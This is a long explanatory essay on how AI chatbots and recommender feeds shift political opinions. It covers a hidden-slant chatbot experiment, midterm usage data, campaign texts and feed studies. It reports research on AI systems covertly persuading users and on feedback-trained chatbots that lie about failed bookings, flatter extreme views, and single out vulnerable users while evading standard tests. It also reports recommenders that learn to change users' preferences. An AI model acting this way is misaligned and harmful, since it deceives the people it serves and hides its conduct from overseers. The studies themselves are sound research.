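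The team chose UBI because it is relevant to many everyday subjects and because many Americans have no firm opinion about it. An AI company might also care about it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied guaranteed payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had moved people's views by 0.034 SD in the intended direction (interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (interval 0.31 to 0.41), or about half a point. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted support for it by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

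An effect of 21 points is close to what Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiments with leading models, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and its true size could be zero or twice the estimate. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. Velez and colleagues had registered that test in advance, so using it was legitimate, but seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

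### How much of the gap low exposure explains

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested money-related questions on its home page, for all groups alike. By the end, 60% of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention UBI at least once, but it did so in only about 3.4% of their conversations. In some of those, it hedged too much to count as arguing its side.

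The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages in everyone the chatbot never reached. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the slanted chatbot raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation about UBI by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share, as in the earlier example of the campaign's texts, gives the effect on the people it did reach:

complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

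The interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14. If low exposure explained the whole difference, the estimate would be close to 0.36. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction, and low exposure accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

The division also assumes that the instruction worked only through conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its side. If hedged mentions also shifted people's views a little, the effect of the clear arguments was smaller than 0.07.

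### Why a passing mention persuades so little

Velez and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because a brief aside is much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation with the slanted chatbot, compared with 212 with the open one. If persuasion rises roughly in proportion to the number of words, one aside would have an effect of about 0.36 × 54/212, or 0.09 SD.

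That looks close to the complier effect, but the people the chatbot reached averaged nearly three persuasive conversations each, so the total effect should have been well above 0.09. Either short mentions persuade less per word than long arguments, or the effect of the earlier conversations had worn off by the final survey.

There is some evidence that the effect wears off. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a passing mention could be weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. When the researchers widened the window to a week, it fell to 0.09 SD. Participants' own habits determined who had a recent opening, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one. Even 0.14 SD is only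 about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, so timing doesn't fully explain the difference either.

The team also checked whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. Using conversations from the first four weeks, they predicted who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This fits the idea that asides are weak, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect the expected difference. The overall effect of 0.034 SD, spread over an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations, is about 0.03 SD per conversation, so an extra 1.1 conversations would add only about 0.03 SD.

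The models themselves could argue well. In a separate test with 1,000 people from an online survey panel, an openly persuasive conversation about UBI shifted views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its optional one. Both shifts were larger than the 0.36 SD among the registered voters. The two samples differ in many ways, but the gap is a hint that survey panels may overstate even the effect of open persuasion.

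### What users noticed

Some people noticed the slant. On five-point scales, people who used the slanted chatbot agreed slightly more than the control group that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend (0.13) or to keep using it (0.14). In standard deviations, the differences on the first two questions were roughly ten times as large after the open conversation.

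Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that secretly steered its users would suffer commercially, but the evidence for this is weak. People with the slanted chatbot trusted the platform as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payment may have kept dissatisfied users from leaving, so actual losses could be larger than measured. Still, a company might not see a problem in its own usage data.

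The participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form told them they might encounter persuasive information. Such suspicion probably matters, since DiGiuseppe and Robison, whom the researchers cite, found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

### Limits that point in opposite directions

The experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in everyday use. The team picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep talking, and added features that created openings for persuasion. Opinions on abortion or a presidential race would probably be harder to move, and the chatbot would get fewer chances to try. On the experiment's platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

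Other features of the experiment could make it understate what a determined company could do. The instruction limited the chatbot to a sentence or two. The slant came only from the system prompt. Nobody had post-trained the model to persuade, although such training considerably increased the effect of some models in the large British trial. The chatbot did not deliberately favour slanted sources when it searched the web. People had used it for about a month before the persuasion began, whereas many users have relied on the same chatbot for years.

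The experiment also covered only one policy. A company could instead slant its chatbot left or right on every political question, which would give it many more chances to influence users, though outsiders would be more likely to notice the pattern. The researchers didn't measure how long the effect lasts. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

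### Writing or deciding with a slanted assistant

Slanted assistants have had clearer effects in experiments where people use them to write something or make a decision. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 whose suggestions favoured one answer. These participants argued the assistant's side more often in what they wrote, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

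GPT-3 is long out of date, but some of the same researchers later found the effect on other issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' views in the direction of the bias. Most people didn't notice the bias, and warning people about it didn't prevent the shift.

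A slanted chatbot can also affect decisions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult a chatbot with a liberal lean, a conservative lean or no added lean. Participants gave opinions on little-known political topics and, acting as mayor, divided a city's budget among public services. Members of both parties tended to move toward the chatbot's lean, even when it went against their own party's.

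The eight-week project included a newer test of this kind. Before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid people on the same platform to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches toward evidence of benefits. For the others, the chatbot gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. The team had not registered this test in advance, but it is useful because the persuasion was hidden and the topic was certain to come up.

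The table puts the project's results in order of size.

| Situation | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden asides about UBI, everyone assigned | After eight weeks | 0.03 SD |
| Hidden asides about UBI, people reached | After eight weeks | 0.07 SD |
| Same, with an opening in the previous 24 hours | After eight weeks | 0.14 SD |
| Hidden slant in an assigned discussion of social media | While the instruction was active | 0.17 SD |
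| Open argument about UBI, registered voters | Immediately | 0.36 SD |
| Open argument about UBI, survey panel | Immediately | 0.56 and 0.82 SD |

Several differences help explain why slanted assistants influence people more in a set task than in ordinary use. The researchers choose the subject, so nearly everyone encounters the slant. The slant also concerns the task itself, whereas an aside about UBI in a conversation about a household budget is easy to skip. The survey usually follows within minutes. Fisher's team also chose topics that many people knew little about, which left more room for the chatbot to shape their opinions.

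Writing with an assistant may also influence people more than reading does, because a person who accepts a suggestion has put the argument under their own name. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views more than reading similar text did. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, since people may also have paid closer attention to the suggestions as they typed. The later surveys are better evidence of people's opinions than the essays, because a writer can accept a sentence to finish sooner without believing it.

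If Ruth asks a slanted chatbot to draft a letter to the council about rent control, these experiments are a better guide to the effect than the UBI result, but the UBI result is the better guide if she uses it to plan meals. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we need to know how often people use chatbots for each kind of task.

### How voters used chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The best usage data come from one company, Anthropic. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. The UBI project found a similar rate for elections on its own platform, where about 0.7% of conversations over the eight weeks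 concerned the midterms.

A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. Imagine that every user has ten conversations a week for the eight weeks before an election and that Anthropic's September rates apply to each of them:

election conversations per user = 80 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.4

requests for a voting recommendation per user = 80 × 0.0001 = 0.008

That would be two election conversations for every five users, and one request for a recommendation for every 125 users. But a few people who care about politics probably account for many of these conversations.

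The rates also rose as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September figure. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. People were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests.

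Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports similar results. Nearly half of political requests led to an explanation, and only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. All these figures are for Claude, whose users may differ from ChatGPT's. They also count what people asked for, and an explanation can be slanted as easily as a recommendation.

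Some voters handed over a large part of the decision to AI. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that people were using AI to research their ballots and to choose candidates. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, had 61 candidates for governor to consider, as well as the less prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Others who had used AI in this way told the newspaper that it helped them vote with more confidence, which would be part of the problem if the answers were slanted.

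### Campaign texts

Some campaigns have used AI-powered text messages to contact voters rather than wait for them to ask questions. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The system can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, was one of the candidates using it, though he told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI".

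Usually a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Most voters don't reply, and in the campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% did. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 500 to 2,000 exchanges of that length.

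Santalucia also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The rates can differ because one person may get several texts and a reply such as "stop" isn't really a conversation. All these figures come from a firm that sells the service, so they are more likely too high than too low.

At these rates, the total effect would be small even under a generous estimate of persuasion. If 1% of the people on a campaign's list had a full conversation that moved them by 13 points on a 0–100 scale, as in the British trial against expert persuaders, average support across the list would rise by 0.13 points. A text exchange that people fit in between other things would probably have a smaller effect than that trial's 14-minute conversations.

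Reluctance to talk may not be specific to texts. Only 73 of 8,000 people, just under 1%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

### Election results and covert operations

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results too. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the ads had worked, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

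At most, this rules out a very large effect. Polls can miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain from advertising. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. AI-generated ads also don't hold a conversation with the viewer, so their failure would be weak evidence about chatbots, whose advantage in experiments seems to come from conversation.

Foreign governments have had even less visible success. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. Many got no replies from anyone else, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

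That evidence is limited because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An operation that runs on an open model, or attracts a real audience without raising suspicion, may never appear in such a report. The first report is also more than two years old. Still, if these operations often changed many people's minds, someone should have found better evidence of it by now.

One project apparently persuaded people outside a laboratory. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma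 counsellor.

Many people condemned the project as unethical, and the researchers dropped it. Its result is therefore less certain than a completed trial's, and the lies make it hard to tell how much the arguments contributed. But the result fits the rest of the evidence well. People on ChangeMyView have already chosen to read opposing arguments, so the AI did not have to get their attention first.

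### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments volunteer for long, dense conversations and trust the AI by default, while a canvasser has to speak before the person closes the door. Linch gives real-world effects more weight than experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability in a broad sense is between that of an average person and an average professional.

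The eight-week experiment supports this argument better than the election results do, because it measured both attention and persuasion in the same people. But it also complicates the argument, because the complier effect wasn't close to the effect of the open conversation, as it should have been if attention only meant seeing the message. People also have to engage with the message, and they don't do that when it is a sentence at the end of an answer about mortgage rates.

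A small effect could still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If 40% of voters use one company's chatbot and a hidden instruction raises a candidate's support among them by 1 point, the candidate's total support rises by 0.4 points, enough to go from 49.8% to 50.2%.

That calculation is optimistic about the company's influence, though. The true effect could be zero rather than 1 point. The estimate comes from an issue chosen because opinions on it are easy to move, and the chatbot always argued against the user's own view. A company that backed one side would send many of its messages to people who already agreed. It would also have to predict which race would be close enough for the effect to matter, and keep the instruction hidden until the vote.

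People may give chatbots more attention as they use them for more things. Anthropic says more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous US election. If one assistant handled a person's searches, shopping and news, it would have far more chances to influence that person than the UBI chatbot had. Huxiu makes this point too, but adds that people have feared each new communication technology and have usually overestimated its effects. More use would increase exposure, but it would make a passing mention more persuasive only if people also came to trust the chatbot more.

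**Requests for advice.** The attention argument is weakest when the user starts the conversation, as Ruth did. Someone who asks how to vote on a ballot measure expects an answer and may have no settled view to defend. Such requests are rare but concentrated in low-profile contests, where voters have few other sources. McQue found that chatbots were recommending candidates, so they don't always refuse or give a neutral summary.

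Velez and colleagues reply that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. This argument is more convincing for a Senate race than for a judicial one, because a committed Democrat like Siebelink may have firm views on the Senate but know nothing about the candidates for a county court. For Ruth, who is undecided about rent control and asks the chatbot directly, the social media test's 0.17 SD is a more realistic starting point than 0.034 SD. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, 0.17 SD is about 4 points.

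Fraud can do harm without persuading many people, unlike an attempt to swing an election. If one person in 1,000 falls for a scam, a million messages produce 1,000 victims, even though the average effect is close to zero. Despite his scepticism, Simon lists scams and recruitment into cults among the dangers.

Someone could also use an AI system to target a single powerful person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a system that tries to influence a decision maker, that person's close allies and constituents, and the social media they all see. Low response rates would offer little protection, because the system could spend months on one target. No experiment has tested anything like this, so the argument is based on reasoning about future systems.

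Average effects are a poor guide to any of these harms. An average shift of 0.034 SD could come from nearly everyone moving slightly, or from a few people changing their minds completely and the rest not at all. In the conspiracy experiments, a minority of people changed their minds dramatically after one conversation. To assess the risk of fraud or radicalisation, researchers would need to report how many people change that much, who they are, and how easily someone could find them.

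## How a recommender system can learn to change its users

Recommendation feeds already have people's attention, which persuasive chatbots struggle to get. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform whose typical user gets about 400 recommended videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. Each response to a video gives the recommender system more data about what that user likes. In theory, a system could also use such data to learn how to change what people like.

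### From a pool of posts to a feed

X's similarity search finds posts from accounts Ruth doesn't follow. It turns her history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose lists are closest to hers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the system in X's 2025 code gathered about 1,700 candidate posts in total. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts Ruth has already seen.

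The system then scores the remaining posts by their predicted reactions and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author before sorting. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the reply weight to 5.

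Adding the predictions together lets a high chance of one reaction make up for a low chance of another. Li and Gao argue that this favours unreliable sources, whose posts get more of their engagement from quick likes and reposts. In their simulation, changing the weights did not reduce that advantage much, but requiring a minimum predicted level of replies and quotes did. They treat replies and quotes as signs of careful thought, which is doubtful, since replies put the angry post about landlords first in the earlier example.

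Finally, Ruth's latest reactions affect her next feed, and further training on many people's reactions can change the model's predictions. But the system gets no reactions to posts it never shows, so its predictions about them can stay wrong for a long time.

### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a feed shows Ruth 20 posts about rent control, one at a time, and each can be moderate or extreme. She clicks a moderate post with probability 0.5 and an extreme one with probability 0.3. Once she has seen five extreme posts, she clicks extreme ones with probability 0.8.

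always moderate: 20 × 0.5 = 10 clicks

always extreme: 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.8 = 13.5 clicks

A system that looks one step ahead always picks a moderate post, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that plans for all 20 rounds picks extreme posts, losing 0.2 of a click in each of the first five rounds and gaining 0.3 in each of the remaining 15. With these numbers, extreme posts yield more clicks overall only if the system plans at least nine rounds ahead.

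Formally, this is a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system whose actions affect the situation it faces next:

- The state is k, the number of extreme posts Ruth has seen, counted up to five. It represents her preferences.
- The action is to show a moderate or an extreme post.
- The reward is 1 for a click. The expected reward is 0.5 for a moderate post and q(k) for an extreme one, where q(k) is 0.3 if k is below 5 and 0.8 if k is 5.
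- A moderate post leaves k unchanged. An extreme post raises it by 1 until it reaches 5.

If V(n, k) is the highest expected number of clicks with n rounds left, then V(0, k) = 0 and:

V(n, k) = max { 0.5 + V(n − 1, k), q(k) + V(n − 1, min(k + 1, 5)) }

Here V(20, 0) is 13.5. The short-sighted system leaves out the two V terms inside the braces. The formula gives no value to Ruth's original preferences, so all the system loses by changing them is the clicks it misses in the process.

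A real system would not know these probabilities, but it could find the pattern through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and shifts toward those that lead to more reward over time. A short-sighted system could also end up showing Ruth extreme posts, without planning to change her. If it happened to show her five while experimenting, it would keep showing them, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

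### What the theoretical work establishes

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at predicting or by changing its audience so that they are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the system does not act on it. Short-sighted systems usually do not act on it, but the paper's experiments suggest that a change in training can cause them to.

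In one test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to value only the current round, and with ordinary training it refused the trade, as it should have. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often accepted the trade, probably because those that did so collected more points over time. Similarly, a company that tries several ranking systems for a month and keeps the one people use most could select a system that changes users, even if that system predicts only immediate clicks.

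Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers who like the top article come back more often. Selecting among copies of the recommender made its predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that this kind of training can increase that drift.

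*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) comes closest to proving that a recommender system can learn to change its users. It presents a causal diagram in which a recommendation can affect a person's preferences, which then affect later clicks and the system's reward. If shifting preferences raises the long-term reward, a system that learns from that reward can learn to shift them. This follows from the diagram, but the diagram doesn't establish that shifting preferences raises the long-term reward in practice or that any particular system would learn to do it.

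They say a system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices could not affect preferences. The system that plans ahead for Ruth meets this definition, because it would show her only moderate posts if it could not change her preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own. The system learned to identify left-wing users, show them mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, and then switch to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. However, a crude rule earned a similar number of clicks by recommending at random for a third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. In this simulation,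 the system learned to tamper with its users even though a company could have avoided tampering and lost few clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting such changes before a company releases a system. The researchers trained a model on people's past choices to infer their preferences and simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender. The simulated users drifted toward preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made simulated users with certain preferences more predictable, so a system could gain by moving users toward those preferences.

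The table shows how much the simulated users valued the items they chose. The second column of figures shows the value of the same items under the users' initial preferences, and the third shows their value under the preferences the users would have developed with a random feed.

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
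| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its items were worthless by the preferences its users had at the start. The penalty, which lowered the system's reward when it moved people away from the two comparison points, fixed most of this problem. It also cut engagement by about 30%, to below that of the short-sighted system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that cares mainly about engagement would have little reason to use the penalty.

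### Chatbots that learn from approval

Training a chatbot on users' ratings gives it a similar incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme views. If Ruth rewarded agreement, a chatbot trained this way would probably praise her existing views on rent control.

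The most worrying result comes from conversations that resembled therapy. The researchers set up 2% of the users to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hide that pattern. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little or no change in the models.

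Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead.

Each training conversation had only one or two turns. Unlike the feed in Ruth's example, the chatbot didn't have to plan far ahead, because the person it influenced gave the reward almost immediately. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, although Williams and colleagues think their method was too unstable to test this properly.

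The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, so the researchers decided what those users would reward. But Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. In April 2025, a milder problem led OpenAI to withdraw a public update to GPT-4o, which had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

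### Whether deployed feeds do this

X's published formula resembles the short-sighted system in the example because it has no term for how a post will change Ruth's later behaviour. Other companies have gone further. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and describe long-term engagement as an increasingly common target.

Outsiders can't settle the question from published code either. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code in X's 2025 release depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Even when a company publishes its weights, outsiders may not know how it chose them. If staff picked the weights that kept people using the app longest, the system could serve a long-term goal without doing any planning itself.

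A feed can also push people toward extreme material without planning ahead or changing anyone's preferences. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet et al., 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that show how. In the main one, 1,534 US participants chose from ranked lists of ten news articles and said whether they would like or share the one they opened. Each choice affected the ranking for later participants.

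One version of the ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave a like or share 100 extra points and used only the activity of people on the reader's own political side. With the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news. People with extreme views liked or shared articles more often, so the articles they chose rose in the rankings and other people clicked on them. For right-leaning readers, articles from the most right-wing outlets moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

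Each participant made only about four choices, on different topics, so changing tastes are unlikely to explain the rise in clicks on extreme content. The experiment also changed two features of the ranking at once, and only the team's simulations separate their effects. Still, the experiment shows that a rise in such clicks is not enough evidence that a system has changed its users.

The experiment on the Chinese platform illustrates a similar difficulty. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75%, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and that their reactions to the reminders revealed an interest they already had.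 The system then recommended more celebrity videos to them. However, the click data alone can't rule out a change in taste.

The simulations also make different assumptions about how preferences change. Krueger and colleagues assumed that exposure increases interest, so a recommender would make someone more left-wing by showing them left-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views provoke people, so it would show right-wing articles instead. A real system would have to learn which effect applies to which users, and the two effects could partly cancel out. Experiments that measure the opinions of people using real feeds are a better guide to the size of any shift.

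Judging a confirmed shift in preferences requires a baseline, as judging outcome harm does. If the baseline is Ruth's starting preferences, everything she learns counts as damage. Carroll and colleagues suggest a random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, but in their simulation the random feed changed users' preferences too. Neither baseline distinguishes a change caused by good evidence from one caused by a week of angry posts. A company could use them to find shifts worth investigating, but it would still have to check whether the posts gave Ruth good reasons to change her mind.

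## Measuring what a social media feed does to political opinions

If conservative users of X see many conservative posts, the feed may have changed their views, or it may have selected posts to match what they already liked. Comparing people who chose different feeds can't separate the two explanations. Researchers have four ways to get better evidence.

The simplest method is to pay people to use a randomly assigned feed, either the platform's algorithmic one or a chronological list of recent posts from accounts they follow. Any later difference in opinion between the two groups is the effect of using the platform's real algorithm instead of the chronological feed. But the algorithm adds, removes and reorders posts at the same time, so this method can't show which kind of post was responsible.

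Researchers can study one kind of post without the platform's permission by building a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends it to their own server and displays the posts in a new order. However, the extension works only on a computer, while most people use social media on their phones. The experiment also measures the effect of the researchers' ranking rather than the platform's.

If a company takes part, its engineers can change the feed on phones too and record exactly what people saw. But the researchers then rely on the company to tell them how its algorithm worked at the time, which became a problem for the largest study of Facebook.

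Researchers can study a feed without human participants by creating automated accounts that follow different people and recording what each account receives. These records can show which posts the feed promotes, but not whether those posts persuade anyone.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a platform's own feed can shift political opinions comes from a study of X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,965 active US users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for a final survey. About 85% said they used that feed always or most of the time.

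At the start, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The feed they were assigned did not depend on this starting setting, so the study contained two experiments. It measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759. The table shows how people who switched differed from those who kept their original setting.

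| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |
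| Overall index of views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on produced statistically significant changes in every outcome except the last, while switching it off produced none. The estimates are rough. The interval around the 4.7-point estimate for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7, and the interval for the overall index runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The index is more trustworthy because it combines many issues into one test, whereas testing each issue separately will sometimes show a change by chance.

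On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, a shift of 0.12 SD would be about 3 points. That is a third of the effect of one open argument with a chatbot in the basic income experiment, but more than three times the effect of eight weeks of hidden asides. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, a feed has an advantage over a chatbot that slips in the occasional sentence, because people open the feed to read what it contains.

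People's party identification did not change, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign war are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than loyalty to a party. Opinions also seemed to shift mostly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that pattern is real, the feed strengthened views people were already inclined to hold and changed few opponents' minds.

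Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was 32.0% in the chronological feed and 33.0% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). Although the algorithmic feed was further right than the chronological one, it still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than two to one.

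More conservative posts, more activists and less news could each have contributed to the change in opinions. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

The overall index rose by 0.02 SD when the algorithm was turned off, and the reported significance level implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If turning the algorithm off had undone its effect, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD. That is well outside the interval, so the difference between the two experiments is unlikely to be due to chance.

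Gauthier and colleagues attribute this result to the accounts people came to follow. The algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users then follow the activists. When these users switch to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow.

The team had permission to check whom 2,387 participants followed. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists, but had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts they followed. Switching it off did not change whom people followed. The researchers also examined the chronological feeds that people who had switched the algorithm on would see if they turned it off again. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these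 feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment.

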